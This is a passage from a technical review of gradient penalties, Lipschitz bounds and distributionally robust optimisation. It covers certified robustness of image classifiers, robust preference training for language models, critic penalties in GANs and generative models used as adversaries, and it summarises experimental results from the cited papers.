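| Network | Lipschitz bound | Shortest attack found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.30 | 0.81 |
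| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.036 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.26 | 1.75 |

The penalty raises both the distance that the Lipschitz bound certifies and the distance that attacks need to change the classification. The certified distance remains much shorter, because a single constant has to cover the steepest part of the network. When perturbations were measured by their largest pixel change, the bound certified no images at any perturbation size. These figures are estimates, since Finlay and Oberman inferred the Lipschitz constants from a sample of gradients.

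They also tried a tighter bound, based on the gradient at each image and an estimate of how far the loss can depart from its linear approximation. For the stronger penalty on CIFAR-10, this bound gave a maximum error rate of 55.3 per cent at 8/255, but the attacks produced 58.7 per cent. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because the departure is hard to estimate. A valid certificate needs a proven limit on that departure.

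Parseval networks instead build the limit into the network by keeping each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that no layer stretches distances and the product of the layer norms stays small. Cranko and colleagues compared them with kernel classifiers trained under a limit on the Lipschitz constant. For a classifier $f$ in a kernel space that also contains its partial derivatives, let $G$ have those derivatives as its columns. The largest eigenvalue of $G^\top G$ bounds the squared Lipschitz constant, and in their simulations this bound was much tighter than one based on the kernel norm of $f$.

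The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 100-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. The Gaussian kernel classifier was more accurate than two versions of the Parseval network on all three datasets, both when the attacks were limited by Euclidean distance and when they were limited by the largest change to any pixel value. A classifier with a different kernel did only about as well as the weaker Parseval network, so the Lipschitz limit alone does not explain the advantage.

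In the CIFAR-10 test, a separate network first turned each image into 512 numbers, and the attacker changed those numbers instead of the pixels. This was easier to set up than an attack on photographs, but it does not establish that the whole system resists altered photographs. Training enforced the Lipschitz limit only at points that a local search had found to be steep, a shortcut that does not guarantee the limit everywhere. The comparison measured accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either method can certify.

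Randomised smoothing, which averages over random noise, gives a different kind of certificate. Finlay and Oberman considered it the most promising method for Euclidean perturbations in 2019, but each prediction took tens of thousands of network evaluations. Randomised smoothing is related to gradient penalties, since training with a little Gaussian noise has approximately the same effect as penalising the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient.

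### Preference training for language models

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply a gradient penalty to language models in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Let $s$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is low when the model has moved strongly towards the preferred answer.

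The model's users may prefer different answers from those preferred in the training data. In Wasserstein DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues define a $W_2$ ball around the preference data and replace the worst case with the first-order penalty, the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss. A second method uses a Kullback–Leibler ball, which gives more weight to pairs with high losses.

The penalty corresponds only loosely to a change in preferences. The first-order theorem they use needs a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but a difference between two groups of people does not shrink as the dataset grows. A changed preference also flips a label, whereas a gradient measures the effect of small changes. If one treats the label as a number between 0 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is $-\beta s$. The penalty then discourages large values of $s$, which makes the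 model less confident about every preference, including those that users share. Text is also discrete, so a gradient with respect to it requires a numerical representation, and the ball describes changes in that representation.

In one experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO's score fell sharply as the preferences changed, while the scores of both robust methods remained stable. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat ordinary DPO on all five objectives in the evaluation, three of which were absent from training. Reward models generated the preferences in both experiments, so the shifts were artificial.

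They also tested general ability on six public benchmarks. On instruction following, the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.48 with ordinary DPO, 0.52 with the better Wasserstein setting and 0.56 with the better Kullback–Leibler setting. A three-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, 0.62 and 0.74 respectively. On the other five benchmarks, Wasserstein DPO stayed within 0.02 of ordinary DPO for both models. The Kullback–Leibler method also raised the larger model's mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.19.

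Reweighting existing pairs thus improved these scores more than the gradient penalty did. The paper reports only the Kullback–Leibler method for an eight-billion-parameter model, because the Wasserstein method needed too much computing power. The paper's theorem on estimation error does not explain the results, since it covers a simpler class of models and the exact worst case instead of the penalty.

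### Natural shifts

A new camera or hospital scanner changes many images in a similar way. For example, it might brighten every pixel by 10/255, which exceeds the limit of 4/255 in the ImageNet experiments but leaves objects just as easy to recognise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Euclidean distance between the original and the brighter version is about 15, almost nine times the average size of the attacks that defeated the penalised ImageNet network. A ball large enough to contain the brighter images would also contain very harmful perturbations that no camera produces.

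The image experiments above attack test images from the same datasets as the training images, so they do not test such changes. The closest experiment to a natural shift is a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. During training, an adversary altered the state that followed each push, with a penalty for each change. The researchers then changed the physics and measured the average number of steps the pole stayed up over 1,000 trials, each capped at 400 steps.

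| Test environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains under changes that were absent from training. But the robust program also learned faster in the original environment, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the adversary made it explore more. Better exploration could explain some of the gain even if the ball is a poor model of the changes in physics. Training a third program with random disturbances of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

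Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an image classifier to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without limiting the size of the gradients. Its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 4/255 was 35.0 per cent, compared with zero for ordinary training. The penalty they used does not come from any ambiguity set, so here too, a gain in robustness is not enough to show that an ambiguity set explains the gain.

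A direct test on hospital images would train classifiers on scans from some hospitals and measure their loss on scans from others, with ordinary training, weight decay and random noise as baselines. It would also estimate the distance between the two sets of scans. The guarantee over the $W_2$ ball could plausibly explain the gain if a $W_2$ penalty helped only when its radius was close to that distance, but it could not if the penalty helped just as much when the distance was far larger than the radius.

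## Experiments on GANs and on generative models used as adversaries

Most recent GANs penalise the critic's gradient. Some of these penalties have the same form as the robustness penalties for small Wasserstein balls, but designers use them mainly to make training converge. The designers' experiments measure how closely the generated images match the original dataset, so they do not test whether a GAN is robust to a change in the real data.

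The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. It fits one normal distribution to an image classifier's internal features for real images and another to its features for generated images, then compares the two distributions by their $W_2$ distance.

### How designers restrict the critic

A Wasserstein GAN minimises $W_1$ only if its critics range over the 1-Lipschitz functions, and an ordinary neural network does not stay within that class. The table lists the main restrictions on the critic, where $\mu$ is a distribution that the designer chooses.

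| Method | Restriction or penalty on the critic $f$ | Test class it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | every weight lies between $-c$ and $c$ | some functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, which depends on $c$ and the network |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2$, with $\hat x$ between a real and a generated image | 1-Lipschitz functions |
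| Spectral normalisation | each weight matrix has operator norm 1 | some 1-Lipschitz functions |
| Fisher constraint | $\mathbb{E}_\mu f^2\le1$ | functions with mean square at most 1 |
| Sobolev constraint | $\mathbb{E}_\mu\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\le1$ | functions with mean squared gradient at most 1 |
| $R_1$ | $\frac\gamma2\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ | Sobolev class with $\mu=P$ |
| $R_2$ | $\frac\gamma2\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ | Sobolev class with $\mu=Q_G$ |

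$R_1$ and $R_2$ are zero-centred penalties, meaning they favour a gradient of zero instead of one. Only clipping and spectral normalisation limit the critic's slope everywhere, and clipping does so crudely. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, weights of at most 0.01 can still stretch a signal by a factor of 5.12. The gradient penalties and the Sobolev constraint control the slope only on average, so the critic can be much steeper where samples rarely fall.

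The choice of norm can matter more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided penalty. In *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10 had an FID of 30.2 with the two-sided penalty and 31.8 with a one-sided penalty on slopes above 1. Measuring the gradient by its largest entry in the one-sided penalty raised the FID to 74.3. For a GAN with a hinge loss, the same change of norm improved the FID from 27.3 to 21.3. A penalty that approximates $W_1$ more faithfully therefore does not reliably produce better images.

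### A critic penalty derived from robustness

The 2017 paper by Gao and colleagues derives a critic penalty directly from DRO. For a fixed generator, an adversary shifts the real data within a $W_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$, and the critic with weights $w$ must separate the shifted data from the generated data:

$$\max_w\;\min_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\alpha}\big(\mathbb{E}_Q f_w-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}f_w\big).$$

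Their small-radius theorem replaces the inner minimum with a gradient penalty, which gives

$$\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_P f_w-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}f_w-\alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla f_w\rVert^2}.$$

The adversary here works against the critic, whereas Husain's works against the generator. The penalty therefore changes which critic training selects. Husain's bound leaves training unchanged.

The experiment compared three networks on CIFAR-10 and on 10,000 aligned photographs of cats. The first used weight clipping. The second replaced clipping with a soft constraint, which penalised the critic when its values at a real and a generated image differed by more than the distance between the two images. The third added the robustness penalty to the soft constraint. All used four-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units.

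On CIFAR-10, the third network learned much faster than the first and reached a higher inception score, a measure of image quality based on a classifier's predicted labels. The second network did not converge. On the cat photographs, the clipped network generated images with little variety, while Gao and colleagues judged the third network's images to be much closer to real photographs.

The second and third networks differed only in the robustness penalty, so the penalty appears to have stabilised training. The comparison with clipping is less informative because it changes two things. The paper shows the scores only as curves. None of the tests shifted the real data. The printed algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. It differentiates the critic with respect to its weights instead of the image, and it averages the gradient norms, which would be the penalty for a $W_\infty$ ball.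 The first discrepancy may be a misprint, since the objective in the text has the correct gradient.

In the later version of their paper, Gao and colleagues present adversarially robust learning as the application instead of GANs. Kuhn and colleagues list Lipschitz and gradient penalties among the methods that stabilise GANs, and suggest worst-case training as a convex substitute for them. Worst-case training is convex only if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out most neural-network critics.

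### $R_1$ as a squared gauge

If $P$ has a positive density, the Sobolev gauge with $\mu=P$ is $\Theta(f)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$. The penalty $R_1$ is therefore $\frac\gamma2\Theta(f)^2$. To see what it does to a Wasserstein-type objective, multiply a critic with gap $g=\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}f$ by a factor $a$. The penalised objective is $ag-\frac\gamma2a^2\Theta(f)^2$, and its maximum over $a$ is $g^2/(2\gamma\Theta(f)^2)$. Maximising over critics then gives

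$$\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}f-\frac\gamma2\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\Big\}=\frac{d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q_G)^2}{2\gamma},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Sobolev test class. With unrestricted critics, $R_1$ thus changes the GAN objective from an IPM to a multiple of its square.

$R_1$ also has a robustness interpretation. Suppose that an adversary can move each real point $x$ at a price of $1/(2\gamma)$ per unit of squared distance. For small $\gamma$ and a smooth critic,

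$$\min_z\Big[f(z)+\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert^2}{2\gamma}\Big]\approx f(x)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The average of the last term over the real data is $R_1$. Training with $R_1$ therefore approximately applies the method of Sinha and colleagues to the critic. That method fixes the penalty for moving data instead of fixing the radius.

Whether the radius or the penalty coefficient is fixed affects whether the generator reaches the data distribution. *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs* (Arbel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple setting from earlier work in which the real data are a point mass at 0 and the generator always outputs one number $\theta$. Let the critic be $f(x)=cx$. Without a penalty, the objective is $-c\theta$. If both networks take very small gradient steps, $\theta$ changes at rate $c$ and $c$ changes at rate $-\theta$, so $(\theta, c)$ moves in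 a circle around the origin.

| Penalty | Formula | What happens to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | circles around 0 without getting closer |
| Two-sided | $\lambda(\lvert c\rvert-1)^2$ | moves away again after reaching 0, because the penalty keeps $c$ near 1 or −1 |
| $R_1$ | $\frac\gamma2c^2$ | settles at 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | $\alpha\lvert c\rvert$ | stops somewhere between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ |

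With the last penalty, training can stop at the wrong value because the adversary can move the real data onto any generated point within $\alpha$. No critic then has a positive robust gap, so the generator gets no signal to improve. Under $R_1$, the adversary gains less from moving data as the critic flattens, so the shift shrinks to zero as training converges.

### Scaled MMD

A GAN can also use MMD with a learned kernel. A network $\varphi$ turns each image into a number, a Gaussian kernel compares these numbers, and training chooses the $\varphi$ that gives the largest MMD. Arbel and colleagues show why this can fail. In the point-mass example, let $\varphi(x)=\psi x$. The supremum of the MMD over all $\psi$ is $\sqrt2$ for every $\theta\ne0$, because increasing $\psi$ moves the two points apart without limit. The loss therefore does not decrease until $\theta$ is exactly 0.

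Their solution divides the MMD by a bound on the size and slope of its test functions. For a kernel $k$ with norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_k$, every function $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu f^2+\mathbb{E}_\mu\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_k^2\le\sigma^{-2}\lVert f\rVert_k^2,$$

where $\sigma^{-2}$ is the sum of $\lambda$, the $\mu$-average of $k(x,x)$ and that of the kernel's mixed second derivatives at $(x,x)$. The scaled MMD is $\sigma$ times the MMD. For the Gaussian kernel above, $\sigma^{-2}=\lambda+1+\mathbb{E}_\mu\lVert\nabla\varphi\rVert^2$, so a steep $\varphi$ has to produce a larger MMD to be worth choosing. In the experiments, the squared loss was

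$$\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{1+10\,\mathbb{E}_P\lVert\nabla\varphi\rVert^2}.$$

In the point-mass example, the square root of this loss has a maximum over $\psi$ of about 0.27 at $\theta=1$ and 0.03 at $\theta=0.1$. The loss now falls as the generator approaches the data.

Arbel and colleagues set $\mu=P$ and note that the resulting distance is no longer an IPM, because the test class depends on one of the two distributions. As with the Fisher ball, this dependence causes no problem in DRO, where $P$ stays fixed. They also prove that the optimised scaled MMD is at most a constant times $W_1$ if $\mu$ has a density and the network's layers do not stretch some directions far more than others. A $W_1$ ball therefore lies inside a scaled-MMD ball of a larger radius, but the constant in their proof grows exponentially with the number of layers.

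The experiments used several GANs with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The spectral versions of the scaled methods write each weight matrix as a matrix of norm 1 multiplied by a learned factor. The scaled Wasserstein GAN divides the usual Wasserstein critic's gap by a similar measure of the critic's size and slope.

| Method | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CelebA |
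|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN, two-sided penalty | 31.1 | 29.2 |
| Sobolev GAN | 30.3 | 16.4 |
| GAN with spectral normalisation | 26.7 | 22.6 |
| Scaled MMD | 31.5 | 18.4 |
| Scaled Wasserstein GAN, spectral version | 28.5 | 14.1 |
| Scaled MMD, spectral version | 25.0 | 12.4 |

Scaling alone did no better than the two-sided penalty on CIFAR-10 but much better on CelebA. Combining scaling with control of the weight matrices gave the best results on both datasets. With spectral normalisation and no gradient control, Wasserstein and Sobolev GANs failed to converge despite many attempts, and an MMD GAN converged on CIFAR-10 but was unstable on CelebA. Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constant, so these failures suggest that bounding the steepest slope is a poor substitute for controlling the slope near the data.

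### What current GANs gain from gradient penalties

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents R3GAN, a simplified design in which $R_1$ and $R_2$ are central. Its relativistic loss compares the critic's scores for each generated image and a real one. This discourages the generator from leaving out whole kinds of image, which can happen when generated images only have to cross a single decision boundary.

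Huang and colleagues removed these components one at a time on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix of kinds in the generated images and the mix in the dataset.

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image generated | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
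| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |
| Classic | $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |

The penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss provided the variety. Varying the strength of $R_1$ between 0.1 and 100 did not prevent the failures. Huang and colleagues had proved that either penalty alone is enough for convergence if both networks start close to the solution, but they are unlikely to be that close early in training.

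When training with $R_1$ alone diverged, the critic's gradient on generated images exploded. The Sobolev class with $\mu=P$ also allows this, because it does not limit a critic's slope where there are no real data. Adding $R_2$ changes $\mu$ to an equal mixture of real and generated data, which limits the slope on generated images too. The test class then depends on the generator, so Husain's theorem no longer applies directly.

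$R_1$ alone can be enough for stable training, as it was for a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN, on photographs of faces. Switching that network to the new loss reduced the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, while modernising the architecture then reduced it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN's FID was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

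They credit the penalties with stability and convergence, although two of their arguments are related to robustness. According to earlier work they cite, $R_1$ approximates adding Gaussian noise to the real images, and $R_2$ does the same for generated ones. This protects the critic against random perturbations rather than worst-case ones. They also found that the critic's gradients had roughly equal mean squares on real and generated images. Under this condition, the critic maximises its margin, which is the distance from the data to the decision boundary. A large margin makes the critic harder to fool, but it implies nothing about how the generator behaves when the real data change.

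Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, use the same two penalties in a GAN that generates 256-pixel ImageNet images in one pass, with an FID of 2.38. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image and penalise the squared change in the critic's output, divided by $0.01^2$, instead of computing gradients. For small noise, this averages to the squared gradient norm. Applying this penalty to only a quarter of each batch did not reduce performance.

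Lin and colleagues use gradient penalties to keep the generator at its equilibrium once it arrives there and to constrain the critic's Lipschitz constant. The penalties achieve the second aim only loosely because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, limiting the average gradient does not limit the largest one. Another source of instability remains, because many different maps from noise to images produce the same distribution, and the generator can drift between them. Lin and colleagues therefore also penalise the squared distance between each noise vector and the image generated from it, and gradually reduce this penalty during training.

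Other designers also tune the strength of the critic penalty. A GAN baseline in *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) reduces the weights of $R_1$ and $R_2$ from 0.05 to 0.005 over training, a schedule chosen by experiment. An estimate of how far the real data might shift would not justify this tenfold reduction.

Critics can also improve other kinds of image generator. Flow-matching models, which turn noise into images in many small steps, normally learn by minimising a squared error. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training two such models with a learned critic instead. Without guidance, which steers generation towards the requested class, the FIDs fell from 8.26 to 3.63 and from 7.17 to 3.57. With guidance, the FIDs improved less, from 2.06 to 1.53 and from 1.86 to 1.80. These results show that a critic can help a generator match its target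 data, but they do not test robustness to a different target.

### Critics as estimates of $W_1$

Several of the earlier guarantees assume an optimal critic. Testing how close trained critics come to optimal requires pairs of distributions whose $W_1$ distance is known. Korotin and colleagues (2022) construct such pairs in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* They start with a 1-Lipschitz function $u$ and move each data point along a line on which $u$ falls by one unit per unit of distance. The average of $u$ then falls by the average distance moved. Because $u$ is 1-Lipschitz, no transport plan between the two distributions can have a smaller average distance, so this distance is $W_1$ and $u$ is an optimal critic.

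They used these pairs to test critics with gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and other restrictions, including on 32-pixel and 64-pixel images. None of the methods computed $W_1$ accurately in high dimensions, but many still approximated the gradient that the generator needs.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk and colleagues (2021) distinguish the Wasserstein distance between whole distributions from the distance between the small batches used in training. They conclude that Wasserstein GANs fail to approximate the distance between distributions, and that approximating the distance between batches more closely leads to worse images.

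Minimising the distance between batches can favour a worse generator, even when that distance is computed exactly. Suppose that the real data are −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and each batch contains one real and one generated point. The expected distance between the two points is 8/9 for a perfect generator and 2/3 for a generator that always outputs 0. Minimising the batch distance therefore favours the constant generator, although its true $W_1$ distance from the data is 2/3 and that of the perfect generator is 0. Stanczuk and colleagues connect such false minima with clustering, since the best single output is the centre of the data.

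Larger batches help very little in high dimensions. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image is a point in a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions. If the population is uniform on that cube and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the earlier lower bound implies that any 64 images are at least 0.4992 from the population, while a single uniform grey image is 0.4998 from it. Real images occupy a much smaller region, so the problem is less extreme for them. Stanczuk and colleagues also question using pixel-by-pixel distance for images, and a better critic would not remove that problem.

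Inaccurate critics weaken some guarantees and invalidate others. If a trained critic has a proven Lipschitz constant $K$, and its average outputs on real and generated data differ by $g$, we can place a threshold halfway between those averages. A $W_1$ shift shorter than $g/(2K)$ then cannot move either average across the threshold. For $g=3$ and $K=2$, this radius is 0.75. An optimal critic might achieve a larger radius, but the guarantee for this one is valid. Here $g$ is the population gap, so an estimate from samples needs an allowance for sampling error. Critics trained with gradient penalties usually lack a proven $K$.

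The bound on a classifier trained with generated data is harder to fix, because it needs an upper bound on the distance, which a trained critic cannot provide. Pairing each generated image with a real one and averaging the distances within pairs gives an upper bound on the $W_1$ distance between the two samples, but a bound on the distance between the populations must also include the large sampling error described above.

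### Training GANs on contaminated data

Contaminated data provide a more direct test of robustness. Suppose that a share $\tau$ of the training data are outliers. Under an IPM, the contaminated distribution is $\tau$ times as far from the clean population as the outliers are. If 5 per cent of the data are outliers at a $W_1$ distance of 20, this distance is 1. Husain's GAN theorem then implies that a generator's $W_1$ distance from the clean population is at most 1 more than its distance from the contaminated data. A generator that exactly reproduces the contaminated data, including the outliers, attains this bound. The theorem therefore limits the harm from contamination but does not imply that a GAN will ignore the outliers.

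A GAN designed to ignore outliers needs the opposite of a worst-case search. In *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020) change the distributions slightly to make the distance between them as small as possible. Training gives each example a weight, which is low for examples that are hard for the generator to reproduce. They used this method to train GANs on datasets containing outliers.

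DRO takes the maximum over a ball, whereas this method takes the minimum. If a fraction $\tau$ of the data are outliers, removing them all and spreading their weight evenly over the clean data requires a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\tau/(1-\tau)$, or about 0.053 for 5 per cent. But the same radius allows training to discard any legitimate group that makes up 5 per cent of the data. If a rare type of scan is harder to generate than the errors, the method will remove the scans first. Whether robustness means keeping or ignoring such a group depends on the application, not on the distance.

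### Generative models as the adversary in DRO

A generative model can also play the adversary when the aim is to train a classifier. Let $q_\psi$ be the distribution that a generative model with weights $\psi$ produces, including labels. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}h_\theta-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi,P)\Big\},$$

where $\tau$ is now the price of departing from the training distribution. Training alternates between two steps. The first changes $\psi$ to make the loss higher without moving too far from $P$, and the second changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the new distribution. This is a GAN-like game, with the same risk that the two networks circle instead of converging.

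If the adversary could choose any distribution, it would do best to multiply each point's probability by $e^{h_\theta/\tau}$ and rescale. For the earlier model A, with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on four points, $\tau=1$ would raise the last point's probability from 0.25 to 0.71. A generative model has to approximate this distribution with the patterns it can represent.

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) use a neural generative model as the adversary for language tasks. They argue that this makes the ambiguity set more flexible and lets the user fit it to the problem. They relax the Kullback–Leibler constraint in the inner problem because the original problem is hard to optimise. Their models were more robust than comparable baselines in both artificial and realistic tests.

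*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Wasserstein balls. Its adversary is a flow, a network that moves the data continuously towards a worst-case distribution. The method of Sinha and colleagues runs a separate search for each training example, while a trained flow can also move new examples to generate more samples from the worst case. However, a deterministic flow cannot split one training point's mass between different places, so it can miss the worst case when the reference distribution is a finite training set, as the hinge-loss examples showed.

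More generally, an adversary restricted to a network can underestimate the worst-case loss and so change which model DRO selects. Suppose the adversary can only raise or lower the weights of the last two points together, perhaps because they share a topic. For model A and a $\chi^2$ ball of radius 0.03, the worst expected loss over the full ball is 0.65, but the restricted adversary reaches only 0.587. Model B has a loss of 0.6 at every point, so full DRO selects B, while DRO with the restricted adversary selects A.

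The restriction may still be desirable, because a worst case that shifts weight towards a whole topic is more useful than one that singles out one mislabelled example. A generative model trained on realistic data may also avoid the distant, implausible inputs that make some Wasserstein penalties large. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* builds this preference into the ambiguity set. The earlier sampling bounds apply only to complete balls, so they cannot establish that such a set contains the population distribution.

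An adversary that generates new inputs must also give them correct labels. If it turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog but keeps the label "cat", the classifier's loss rises for a reason unrelated to robustness, and training on the picture teaches the classifier the wrong label. Reweighting real examples avoids this problem but produces no new inputs.

If a trained adversary produces a distribution within the ball, the expected loss under that distribution is a lower bound on the worst case, whereas a gauge penalty gives an upper bound. Computing both shows how much remains unknown. If the adversary raises the expected loss by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.25, the worst-case increase is between those two values. If the penalty is 20 instead, the adversary may have failed to find a much worse distribution, or the penalty may be very loose, and a better search or a tighter bound is needed to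 tell which.
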